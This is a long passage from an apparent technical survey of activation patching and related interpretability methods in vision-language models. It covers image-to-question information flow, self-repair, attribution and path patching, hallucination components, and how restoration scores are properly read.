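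Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that image information reached the final token through the question instead. They used six types of question about photographs from GQA and blocked connections in windows of nine layers. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the final token's connections to the question lowered the probability of the right answer by up to about 30%. Blocking its connections to the image had little effect, with a slight drop on only one question type.

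Zhang and colleagues found larger effects when they blocked information flow from the image tokens to the question tokens. The answer's probability fell by about 60% on average when the blocked window was centred on the first few of the model's 40 layers. Four question types showed another drop, averaging about 21%, around layer 10. The early drop came mainly from blocking image tokens outside the objects in the question, and the later one from blocking the objects' tokens. They conclude that general information about the image moves to the question tokens first, followed by details of the relevant objects, and that the result then passes to the final token.

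Salazar and colleagues reconcile the two studies by arguing that both routes exist and that the task, the prompt and the intervention affect which one an experiment reveals. Their paired patches on Neo's own questions support this explanation for Neo's results, because the answers followed the image tokens. Three of Zhang's six question types list two options, as in "wood or metal?", and listing options shifted recognition towards the question's tokens in Qwen3-VL-4B. Zhang's questions about spatial relations also match a task for which paired patching found the route through the question.

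This is still an interpretation, since Salazar and colleagues did not repeat the GQA experiments with paired patches. Their knockouts in LLaVA-1.5-7B don't reproduce Neo's result either. Blocking the final token's attention to the entire image changed accuracy by at most 5.5 points on any of ten datasets, whereas performance fell by a third when Neo and colleagues blocked one object and its surroundings. The ten datasets did not include Neo's questions, so answers about small objects in photographs may depend more on the direct route than answers about large shapes do.

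Longer answers provide evidence for both routes. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) had InternVL2-76B describe 80 photographs while some tokens could not read the image. They compared the objects it mentioned with those in its normal descriptions, using an F1 score, which is 1 when the two lists match and 0 when they share nothing. When the generated words could not read the image, the score was 0.4, so the tokens of the query, "describe the image", must have carried a rough summary of the scene. When the generated words could read the image but the query could not, the score was 0, so direct access to the image was not enough, as with shape recognition in LLaVA.

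### Self-repair in language models

Researchers had already found backup mechanisms in text models. *The Hydra Effect (2023)* reports that removing one attention layer's output caused another layer to compensate. In the name-completion task that Zhang and Nanda later used to compare noise with token replacement, removing the heads that copy the right name activated backup heads. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such cases as OR gates and note that the compensation is usually incomplete. If a component normally adds *X* to the right answer's logit, the backup might replace about 0.7*X*, leaving a visible effect of 0.3*X*.

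Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families compensated for the removal of single attention heads on ordinary training text. The compensation varied greatly between prompts and was sometimes larger than the head's original effect. Part of it came from the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits, so removing one contribution can make the others count for more. Small groups of neurons that normally erase part of a head's output also contributed, because they erase less when the head is missing.

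Backup components are hard to find by noising because they seem unimportant while the main component works. *Every Ablation Is a Dose (2026)* mentions that researchers can find them by removing the main components first and then looking for others whose removal has become more harmful.

Salazar and colleagues regard their result as a stronger form of self-repair, since their model kept almost all its accuracy instead of compensating only partly. The comparison is uneven, though, because they measured accuracy and the 0.7 figure refers to logits. A model whose logit margin falls from 10 to 7 loses 30% of that margin but still gives the same answer. The mechanism may also differ. In the noise-image experiment, the inserted question states came from a normal run with nothing missing, so they already contained the backup information and no component had to change its behaviour to produce it.

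### Seeing blue and remembering red

In the experiments above, patching in one direction restores a correct answer and patching in the other breaks it. Lietzow and colleagues instead patched between two runs in which the model answers correctly. In the visual run, it gives the colour shown in a picture, such as that of the blue strawberry, and in the memory run, it gives the object's usual colour. They swapped activations at the final token in both directions and computed a restoration score for each direction. The margin, Δ, is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue".

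Patching from the visual run into the memory run tests whether a state can change "red" to "blue", and patching in the other direction tests the reverse. The table gives the first layer at which patching the final token's residual stream changed half the answers. The last two columns show how many answers changed when the researchers removed a group of influential attention heads, discussed below.

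| Model | Pictures | Visual state into memory run | Memory state into visual run | Memory answers changed by removal | Visual answers changed by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73 | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 212 | Layer 18 | Layer 21 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 80 | Layer 12 | Layer 31 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | Layer 13 | Layer 25 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
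| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

In every model, visual states begin to determine the answer at an earlier layer than memory states do. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models answer from the image by default and need additional computation to override that default and answer from memory.

Counts of changed answers can exaggerate such a difference. Suppose Δ is 3 in the memory run and −9 in the visual run. If a patch moves Δ a third of the way towards the donor's value, the memory run goes from 3 to −1 and its answer becomes "blue", while the visual run goes from −9 to −5 and its answer stays "blue". The memory answers may well have smaller margins, since these models often gave the picture's colour even when asked for the usual one. But smaller margins can't be the whole explanation, because the restoration scores also rose earlier when visual states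 were the donors.

To find the influential heads, Lietzow and colleagues plotted each head by its two restoration scores. Only 2.5–4.8% of heads stood out, mostly in the second half of the network. In each model, between 8 and 24 heads moved the answer towards the donor's when patched in either direction. Zeroing these heads' outputs at the final token changed most memory answers but few visual ones.

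Lietzow and colleagues describe these heads as both necessary and sufficient for answering from memory. The removal experiment supports necessity. For sufficiency, they cite single-head patches that changed 26.9–74.0% of answers, but those patches inserted visual states into the memory run, so they broke the memory answer instead of restoring it. Inserting memory states into the visual run could have shown sufficiency, but patching any single head this way changed only 0–2.6% of answers.

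Removing heads one at a time can also hide their importance. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 85.5% of the answers changed by removing all 21 heads in the group could not be changed by removing any single head. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and removing just one head changed 58.7% of memory answers.

Comparing prompts may favour heads that process the instruction to answer from memory. When Lietzow and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed the object's colour in the picture, they selected a partly different group of heads. Removing that group changed 40.6% of visual answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 32.1% in LLaVA-NeXT, but only 1.8% in PaliGemma 10B. So in some models, visual answers depend more on particular heads than the first experiment suggested. The asymmetry reappeared on a separate set of strange images, such as a snowplough clearing sand, where removing the heads changed 38–59% of memory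 answers and 4–14% of visual ones. That test had only 17–33 usable images per model, and the difference was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

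## Attention heads and chains of effect between sites

Patching the whole residual stream at a token shows where a model holds the information behind an answer, but not which components put it there. Finding which attention heads and MLPs matter requires patching their outputs separately. Even then, high scores for two components don't show that one affects the answer through the other. Testing that requires a different experiment.

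### Patching a single head or MLP

An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the position it writes to with a key vector from each position it can read from. Its output is the weighted sum of the value vectors from those positions. An experimenter can replace any of these vectors, or the output of an MLP.

| Vector replaced | What the patch changes |
|---|---|
| Query | What the head looks for |
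| Keys | Which positions match the query |
| Values | What the head brings back, with its attention unchanged |
| Head output | The head's whole contribution at that position |
| MLP output | The MLP's whole contribution at that position |

Later layers recompute as usual after the patch, so the score includes any effect the component has through them.

The number of patched runs grows quickly with the number of heads and tokens. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, and a prompt in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* has about 600 tokens.

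| Sweep, for one pair of inputs | Patched runs |
|---|---|
| Residual stream at one token, every layer | 36 |
| Attention and MLP outputs at one token, every layer | 72 |
| Every head's output at one token | 1,152 |
| Every head's output at every token | About 690,000 |

That study patched every head on 200 pairs, which takes at least 230,400 runs for each kind of patch. It saved time by processing the image once per input and recomputing only the text after it, since a patch to later text can't affect the image tokens.

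### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a way to estimate all these effects at once, which Bhutani and colleagues later used to rank image tokens. For the margin *M*, the estimated effect is the dot product of its gradient in the corrupted run and δ, the difference between a component's clean and corrupted vectors:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \delta \cdot \nabla_h M, \qquad \delta = h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corrupted}}$$

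Computing the estimates for every component at every position takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Dividing an estimate by the gap between the clean and corrupted margins gives an estimated restoration score.

The estimate assumes that the margin changes in a straight line between the two states. The true effect has further terms:

$$\Delta = \delta \cdot \nabla_h M + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

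*H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Doubling δ doubles the estimate but quadruples the second term, so attribution patching works best when the clean and corrupted states are close.

Attention is a common source of error in gradient estimates of patching effects. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives one of them 99.9%. A patch to its query lowers that token's score by 10, and its share falls to about 4%. But the softmax, which turns scores into shares, is almost flat at 99.9%, so the gradient predicts a fall of only one percentage point and the head appears unimportant. *AtP* (2024) reports many such misses, especially for queries and keys. To correct them, it recomputes the softmax exactly and approximates only what follows.

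Estimates can also be too high. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates for connections between components correlated only weakly with exact results (R² = 0.27) and, judging by the fitted line, were about twice as large as the true effects.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the response of the rest of the network, not to the patched component's own nonlinearity. They propose a reliability score that compares the leading error with the estimate:

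$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

The estimate is probably accurate if this score is close to zero, but the error may be as large as the estimate if the score is near 1. Computing the score takes one more backward pass, which is much less compute than a second full sweep if the experimenter checks only a few components.

Another option is to shortlist components with attribution patching, then patch those components exactly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes this procedure for models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The exact patching catches overestimated effects, but it can't recover components that attribution patching missed.

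Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, also measured some components whose estimates were small. They corrected the unchecked estimates using the median error in a sample from the whole range. In the language model Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

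### The same task in images and text

Attribution patching makes it practical to score individual MLP neurons. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (*Same Task, Different Circuits*, 2025) used it to study why vision-language models usually do better on a task when it is presented in text than in an image. In one of their five tasks, the model counts the bananas in a picture or the word "banana" in a list.

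They studied Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, and scored each attention head and MLP neuron at each position. To reduce the error from the linear approximation, they averaged gradients from five points between the two inputs. They then looked for the smallest set of top-scoring components that kept more than 80% of the model's normal preference for the right answer when they replaced the states of all other components with states from another prompt. Because this test actually replaces the states, the final circuits don't depend on the approximation alone. If the estimates missed an important component, the circuit would probably just be larger than necessary.

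On average, the text circuits contained 7% of components and the image circuits contained 15%, and the two versions of a task shared only 18%. The researchers also measured overlap separately for three parts of the prompt, on a scale where 0% is the overlap expected by chance.

| Part of the prompt | Overlap between image and text circuits | Effect of swapping this part |
|---|---|---|
| The image, or the text that replaces it | Almost none | Performance falls to that of random components |
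| The question | 12% | Little change |
| The final token | 38% | Little change |

A swap here means using the components from the other version's circuit in one part of the prompt. For example, a model answering about a picture could use the components that normally process the question in the text version. The model still performed well after this swap, so different sets of components can do much the same work on the question. But components that process a list of words can't replace those that process an image.

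Nikankin and colleagues also found that image-token states gradually become more similar to the states of the matching text, but mostly in later layers, after much of the image information has moved to the question tokens. They therefore copied image-token states from later layers back into earlier ones. The donor and receiver states came from the same image and differed only in layer. With the best-performing layers, accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. Copying states back in this way usually helped text prompts less, so the extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

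### Heads that carry spatial relations

In smaller models, an experimenter can patch every head exactly. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* does this for three models, using pairs of images in which two objects swap places. Each patch replaces one head's output at all token positions.

The highest scores in the vision encoder were 0.025 in Ministral3-3B and InternVL3.5-4B and 0.05 in Gemma3-4B, excluding the front–behind questions that Gemma answered at chance. The language models had a few heads with much higher scores, mostly in the middle and late layers.

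| | Gemma3-4B | Ministral3-3B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the language model | 272 | 832 | 1,152 |
| Highest restoration score | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Heads whose removal cuts the effect by 90% (median) | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Accuracy before steering | 69.4% | 85.0% | 96.5% |
| Average gain from steering | 7.9 points | 6.5 points | 1.4 points |

The researchers removed a head by replacing its output with its average over the dataset. Removing about 1% of heads or fewer was typically enough to destroy the model's preference for the right answer. But when they kept the strongest heads and removed the rest, they had to keep 71–100% of heads to retain more than half of the effect. The few strong heads therefore depend on computation elsewhere in the model, such as locating the two objects.

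In Ministral, the same six heads ranked among the top ten for left–right, above–below and front–behind questions. NOTICE had also identified a few heads that mattered across datasets.

The researchers then used the selected heads to steer the models. For each head, they computed its average output μ and a direction *v* that separates its outputs for opposite answers, such as "left" and "right". They changed its output *h* to

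$$h' = h + \alpha \langle h - \mu,\, v \rangle\, v$$

With α set to 2.75, the head's deviation from its average along *v* becomes 3.75 times as large. A head that leans towards "left" leans further, and one close to its average hardly changes. The rule doesn't supply the right answer, so it can also amplify a mistake.

The gains varied widely around the average. Ministral gained 21.3 points on one set of questions and lost 2.3 on another. Steering randomly chosen heads did not reproduce the gains. Average F1 scores on general image questions fell by at most 1.9 points. The selected heads were identified using pairs the models had answered correctly, yet amplifying them also corrected some wrong answers. In those cases, the heads probably already pushed the output towards the right answer, but too weakly to determine it.

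### Components behind object hallucinations

Liu and colleagues patched coarser components, whole attention layers and MLPs, to study why models hallucinate objects that aren't in a photograph. The five models they tested, from four families, hallucinated in 12.6–15.9% of cases.

One study compared each component's effect on questions the model answered correctly with its effect on questions where it hallucinated. It assigned components with a larger effect on correct answers to a "grounding pathway" and those with a larger effect on hallucinated answers to a "hallucination pathway".

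| Model | Components tested | Grounding pathway | Hallucination pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72 | 14 | 12 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 64 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 80 | 11 | 20 |
| InternVL3-8B | 56 | 21 | 6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 96 | 29 | 16 |

In all five models, hallucination components cluster in the early layers and near the ends of the network, while grounding components cluster in the middle and late layers. However, the models have little in common layer by layer, and even the two InternVL3 models are no more alike than models from different families.

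These labels come from comparing scores, so Liu and colleagues tested them by intervening again. They multiplied the outputs of the hallucination components by 0.25 in Qwen3-VL and by 0.5 in the other models. Hallucinations fell by 40–76%, and accuracy fell by at most two points. LLaVA needed a narrower intervention, because weakening all 30 components lowered its accuracy by nine points. Weakening only the ten strongest cut its hallucination rate from 5% to 3%, a difference of at most eight answers in a test of 400.

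A model that answered "no" more often would also hallucinate less, but it would miss objects that are there. The small loss of accuracy limits how much of the improvement could come from answering "no" more often. Weakening random components did not reduce hallucinations and tended to increase them. Switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance.

The same intervention reduced false statements about relations between objects by 36–47% in three of the five models. It had little effect on false statements about attributes such as colour, except in Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B. Different components may cause the attribute errors.

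Liu and colleagues also restored all the components of a pathway together. The joint effect averaged only 32% of the sum of the separate effects' absolute values. They conclude that the components carry overlapping information. However, some of the shortfall must come from cancellation, because the separate effects often had opposite signs. For example, two independent effects of +3 and −1 give a joint effect of 2, which is half the sum of their absolute values.

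Overlap can also arise because one component feeds another. If an MLP uses the output of an earlier attention layer, restoring the attention layer also partly repairs the MLP's output. The two separate scores then count some of the same effect twice.

### Why two high scores don't make a chain

Separate scores for two sites can't show whether one affects the answer through the other or each affects it independently. When Niu and colleagues swapped legend entries, for example, the legend's image tokens mattered most in early layers and the series name in the question mattered most in middle layers. The colour information may pass from the legend to the series name and then to the answer, or the legend may affect the answer mainly by another route while the series name holds a second copy.

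Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem using three components. In one arrangement, A affects the output C only through B. In another, A affects C directly, and B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A and B separately can give the same results in both. To tell the arrangements apart, an experimenter has to restore A while preventing B from changing.

### Restoring the legend, then resetting the series name

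Niu and colleagues ran this kind of test on the legend charts:

1. They started a run on the edited chart and restored the legend's clean image tokens at an early layer.
2. The model continued its computation, so the question's tokens could take up information from the restored legend.
3. At a deeper layer, they reset the series name's tokens to the values they have in an unpatched run on the edited chart.
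4. They measured how much restoration remained.

The reset would do nothing without the legend patch, because the tokens would already have those values. Any loss must therefore come from undoing a change that the restored legend caused. Niu and colleagues chose the reset layer with the largest loss on the pilot queries they also used to choose the legend layer, and measured the effects on the other 400 queries.

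| States reset at the deeper layer | Restoration, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Restoration, InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.967 | 0.910 |
| Series name in the question | 0.541 | 0.701 |
| Category name in the question | 0.932 | 0.909 |
| Bars in the queried category | 0.967 | 0.909 |
| Bars in another category | 0.967 | 0.910 |

Resetting the series name removed 44% of the legend's effect in Qwen and 23% in InternVL. This is good evidence that part of the effect passes through the series name tokens, which the two separate layer sweeps could not show. Resetting the category name in Qwen also removed a small part of the effect, which makes sense because the category tokens come after the series name in the question and can attend to it.

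More than half of the effect remained in both models. If all the information had passed through the series name after the reset layer, restoration would have dropped to about zero. Some information may go from the legend to the final token directly, or through other words in the question.

Some of the remaining effect could still pass through the series name. Later tokens may have attended to it before the reset, and it can attend to the restored legend again in later layers. The 44% and 23% therefore don't measure its full contribution. Resetting the series name at every layer after the legend patch would prevent both. Resetting all the question's tokens together would show how much of the effect bypasses the question.

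### Path patching

Path patching isolates a narrower connection. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), researchers used it to map the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. They chose an attention head as the sender and a receiver, such as the queries of a later head. They ran the model on both inputs, then reran it on the original with the sender's output taken from the other input and every other head's output held at its original value. They recorded what reached the receiver, inserted only that into a final run on the original input, and measured the change in the logit difference.

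Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route from the sender to the receiver through a third head. The rescue-and-reset experiment doesn't hold them fixed, so it shows that part of the legend's effect passes through the series name, but not which heads transmit it. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction about its own version of path patching, which leaves the other components free to change. That version measures the sender's effect through the receiver, including any intermediate steps, so it doesn't establish direct communication between the two.

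*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to whole sets of paths, so researchers can test whether only certain paths matter. Testing every connection takes a lot of compute. Qwen3-VL-8B has 645,120 pairs of heads in different layers, so it makes sense to narrow down the candidates first.

### Following a location from head to head

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* patches the separate parts of a head and tests the links between heads. Qwen3-VL-8B is given a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside, and answers questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The donor and receiver runs use questions about different shapes, and their strips have different layouts and letters. If the donor's answer is in panel 3, a patch that copies the finished answer will make the model give the donor's letter, while a patch that copies only the location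 will make it give the letter in the receiver's own panel 3.

Patching the whole residual stream at the final token changed almost nothing up to layer 20. At layers 23–29 it transferred the location, and from layer 30 it transferred the donor's letter. The researchers then patched the heads and identified three groups that handle the location in turn:

- Binding heads work at the word for the shape and find the matching panel. Patching the outputs of 16 of them transferred the location in 85.9% of cases.
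- Relay heads work at the final token and fetch the location from the word for the shape. Patching the values that 16 of them read transferred the location in 87.5% of cases.
- Gaze heads also work at the final token and read the letter from the panel. Patching the queries of 32 of them transferred the location in 74.0% of cases.

Random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1% of cases when patched like the binding heads, and never when patched like the gaze heads.

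Patching a head's output replaces its whole contribution, while patching its queries or keys can show what each supplies. Suppose the donor's question is about a heart and the receiver's is about a star. When the researchers patched only the queries of eight heads at the word for the shape, the model usually gave the letter inside the receiver's heart (81.0%), so the queries carry the request. When they patched in the donor's image keys for eight heads instead, the model usually looked where the star had been in the donor's picture (83.1%), so the keys carry the layout.

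These results don't prove that the groups form a chain. To test that, the researchers patched the binding heads while holding one later group at its original state, much as Niu and colleagues reset the series name.

| Patch | Most common result | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Binding heads patched | Letter at the donor's location | 85.9% |
| Binding heads patched, relay heads read original values | Receiver's original answer | 99.8% |
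| Binding heads patched, gaze heads keep original queries | Receiver's original answer | 98.4% |
| Binding heads patched, random heads keep original queries | Letter at the donor's location | 86.5% |

They also tested whether the relay heads alone could pass on the effect of patching the binding heads. In an otherwise unpatched run, they let only the relay heads read the shape word's activations from after the binding heads' patch. The model answered from the donor's location in 89.0% of cases. So for this task, the relay heads are enough to carry the location onwards, and the patch has almost no effect without them.

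This chain looks much more complete than the one from the legend to the series name. One reason may be that these tests hold particular inputs to selected heads fixed across many layers, while Niu and colleagues reset one group of tokens at a single layer. The measures also differ, and counting answers misses smaller shifts in the margin.

Even here, the model can get the answer without the chain. When the researchers stopped the gaze heads from reading the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases, because tokens between the shape word and the final token had also picked up the letter. Blocking both routes left only 2.6% of answers correct.

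## What a restoration score shows and what it does not

When Niu and colleagues restored the changed band at the top of a bar in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average restoration score was 0.783. This shows only that, for this model and these 500 pairs of charts, inserting the band's clean vectors at the projected site moved the model's preference between the two answers by an average of 78% of the gap between the edited and clean runs, while all other image tokens stayed as they were in the edited chart.

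Changing any of these conditions can change the score. The same band scored higher in InternVL3.5-8B, and also in Qwen when the patch covered larger blocks of tokens. Because the other tokens still come from the run on the wrong chart, the score measures the effect of a clean band in that run, which may differ from its effect when the model reads a chart normally.

It is tempting to read more into a high score. Each of the stronger readings below may be true, but needs a further experiment.

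| Stronger reading | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|
| The model stores the information at this site | Patch from donors that separate the fact from other content, and patch earlier and neighbouring sites |
| The model needs this site | Corrupt the site in a clean run, alone and together with possible backups |
| The score is the site's share of the computation | Patch sites together as well as separately |
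| The site does the same job for other inputs | Repeat the patch on new kinds of images and questions |
| Changing the site will fix errors | Change it on new inputs, and compare with equally large changes elsewhere |

### Stored, readable and used

A high score shows that the inserted vectors can influence the answer from that site, but not that they contain the answer. Huang and Chang demonstrate this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes, which it learned to do without mistakes. They then patched tokens between images with different counts and trained linear probes to read the count from individual tokens.

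In the middle layers, patching a shape's token often changed the model's count, although probes could read the count from such tokens only poorly. In the final layers, probes on these tokens were more than 90% accurate, but patching the tokens had no effect. The model makes its prediction from a separate token, called CLS. Probes could read the count from CLS by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

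Some of this mismatch follows from the architecture. No layer reads the shapes' tokens after the last layer, so patching them there can't have any effect, whatever they contain. When the CLS token is patched in a middle layer, later layers can still write the receiver's count back into it.

In one test, the clean image had a rectangle and two squares, and the corrupted image had only the rectangle. Restoring the rectangle's middle-layer token raised the model's count from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The token may indicate that there are other shapes but not how many, or it may hold the count in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images in one model, so it isn't clear how common this is.

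The same mismatch can occur within a single vector. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares navigation problems with Boolean ones in Qwen3-VL-8B. It reports that one direction at layer 8 had a far stronger effect on the model than any of 100 others of equal length. Yet a probe restricted to that direction distinguished the two kinds of problem only 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

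Bhutani and colleagues showed with probes that information can also remain readable after it stops affecting the model's output. They found the same with the logit lens, which applies a model's final normalisation and output layer to an earlier vector to see which words it makes most likely. Beyond the repair limit, the lens still recovered 67–98% of what it recovered from clean images, depending on the model and the vectors.

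### Errors despite readable evidence

If a model labels a red traffic light green, it may have failed to encode the red, or it may have encoded it and failed to use it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how often each happens. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs.

Their probe, VELens, applies the model's output layer to the object's image tokens at every language layer. It checks how high the right word, such as "red", ranks against the alternatives, and passes the scores from all layers to a small classifier. A second probe tests whether the model has located the object. When both probes succeed but the model's answer is wrong, the researchers count the error as a failure to use the evidence. By this measure, these failures make up 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and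 70.0% of Qwen's.

Since the probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the model encoded the evidence, *m* the share in which the probes don't find it, and *m*<sub>noise</sub> the same share after adding noise to the object. Then

$$\mu \geq 1 - \frac{m}{m_{\text{noise}}}$$

For LLaVA, the probes detect no evidence in 15.6% of errors (*m*), and the reported bound of 77.5% implies that *m*<sub>noise</sub> is about 69%. The argument is that the probes should fail to find evidence at least 69% of the time when it is missing, so it can be missing in at most 22.5% of errors and must be present in at least 77.5%. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%.

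This assumption could fail if the probe relies on other clues. For example, it might rank "yellow" highly because it detects a banana, even if the model has not encoded its colour. Adding noise to the banana would also hide its identity, so the probe would fail more often than it would on an ordinary picture with no colour information, and the bound would be too high.

To test whether models could use the evidence that the probes detected, the researchers increased the attention from every text token to the object's image tokens. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had detected evidence and 12% of the others. The probes therefore seem to find something useful, but about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained despite the extra attention.

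### A null result on yes-or-no questions

In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) collected 200 wrong answers from each of three models on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in a photograph, then read and patched the states behind these errors. An error counted as having an encoded answer if the logit lens, applied at the last text token, gave the right answer as the top word in any of 12 to 21 middle layers.

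Each donor was a question the model had answered correctly, and its right answer was the opposite of the receiver's. Each patch replaced the residual stream in one layer, at the first token, the last image token or the last text token. A finer sweep replaced the output of one attention head at a time. A patch succeeded if it changed the receiver's wrong answer to the right one.

| Model | Errors with the right answer readable | Most successes at one layer and position | Most successes for one head |
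|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.5% | 0 of 50 | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.0% | 0 of 44 | 0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.5% | 1 of 50 | 13 of 50 |

Zhang concludes that the encoded answer doesn't cause the final one. The patches don't test this well, because they would probably have failed even if it did. Suppose the receiver's correct answer is "yes" but the model outputs "no". The donor must be a case where the correct answer is "no" and the model outputs "no". If the patch transfers the donor's answer perfectly, the model will still output "no" for the receiver, which counts as a failure.

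Zhang required the donor and receiver to have opposite answers to prevent an answer transplant, but with only two possible answers, the donor then always supplies the wrong answer for the receiver. At the last text token, the patch also overwrites the vector in which "yes" was readable. Patches at the first token could not have worked either, because that token comes before the image and attends only to itself, so its vector should be the same in both runs.

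A more informative test would insert the same donors into runs that correctly answer "yes". If the site matters, those answers should change to "no". Questions with more than two options would also help, because the donor's answer, the receiver's mistake and the right answer could all differ.

The readable answers may not reflect the image either. In LLaVA, the lens found the right answer in all 148 cases where the model wrongly said "no", but in only about one of the 52 where it wrongly said "yes". The middle layers would produce this pattern if they usually favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed. Checking the lens on questions that the model correctly answers "no" would help test this.

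Another of Zhang's experiments fits this explanation. Adding LLaVA's middle-layer prediction to its final logits corrected 128 of 149 wrong "no" answers and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers. A constant push towards "yes" would also correct only wrong "no" answers. Zhang reports that applying one such intervention to a whole test does not raise overall accuracy.

#### The exceptional head

The one clear exception was head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3. Zhang tested it again on 50 new pairs with several controls.

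| Inserted at the last text token | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| Donor's output for this head | 16 of 50 |
| Random vector of the same length | 7 of 50 |
| Zeros | 5 of 50 |
| A different head in the same layer | 0 of 50 |
| The same head number in layer 19 | 3 of 50 |

The effect depends on the location, since patching the neighbouring head did nothing. But the head's output in the donor run does not obviously contain the right answer. When Zhang projected this output onto the vocabulary, neither "yes" nor "no" was ever among the top five words. The head gives 96% of its attention to its own position and almost none to the image. Replacing its output with zeros or random vectors also corrected some answers, and the donor output's advantage over random vectors was not quite significant (*p* = 0.056). The head may normally help maintain the wrong answer, so disturbing it sometimes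 corrects the answer.

The size of the null result is also unclear. Zhang describes the Qwen head sweep as 21 layers, three positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs, for a total of 12,600 patched runs, but those numbers multiply to 100,800. The stated total would fit four heads instead of 32, and the middle range given for Qwen has only 12 layers. The appendix reports no successes in one place and one success in 50 in another. For the whole-vector patches, the 95% confidence intervals extend to 7% in LLaVA, 8% in Qwen and 11% in InternVL3, so even a better-designed test of this size could have missed a small effect.

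### Necessity and shares

A site with a high restoration score may still be unnecessary, because the model can have other ways to reach the answer. When patching a set of sites restores the answer, Heimersheim and Nanda describe that set as a cross-section of the circuit, meaning that it carries enough information at some stage for the rest of the computation to succeed. The set may not be the smallest one that works, and it leaves out the earlier components that produced the patched activations.

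A site's score also isn't its share of the total effect, since the scores for two regions of a bar can add up to more than the score for the whole bar. Components that oppose the right answer make shares even harder to interpret. Suppose three components contribute +3, +3 and −3 to a gap of 3. Restoring only the first gives a score of 1, the same as restoring all three. Heimersheim and Nanda regard judging circuits with such components as an unsolved problem.

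### States that no normal run produces

Most patched runs combine states that would never occur together in an unpatched run. After a late patch, for example, a bar's tokens may indicate 20 while the question's tokens still hold 25. The model's response to this combination may not reflect how it normally reads a chart.

Huang and Chang found such responses in their counting model. They used a clean image with four shapes and a corrupted one with only a rectangle, then restored the tokens for the rectangle and one square. The model counted three shapes when they patched layer 6 or 7, two when they patched layer 8, and one from layer 9 onwards. The counts of three and two were wrong for both images.

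Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching between real inputs because it tends to disturb the model less than replacing states with zeros or averages. Each inserted vector at least comes from a normal run, unless the experimenter replaces only part of a vector.

#### Patching one direction

A vector can hold many facts at once, so researchers sometimes patch only its component along a direction *v* of length 1:

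$$\tilde{h} = h^{\text{receiver}} + \left(v \cdot h^{\text{donor}} - v \cdot h^{\text{receiver}}\right) v$$

If patching *v* changes the answer as intended, *v* appears to carry the relevant fact. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the patch can also change the answer by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use.

The paper's example is a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always 0, and the third passes *x* to the output.

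If the receiver's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, patching along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the donor's answer, although the third unit still holds 1. This happens because the first unit's value differs between the two runs, and the patch turns part of that difference into a change in the second unit. The first unit can't affect the output, but the second can, even though its value is the same in every unpatched run.

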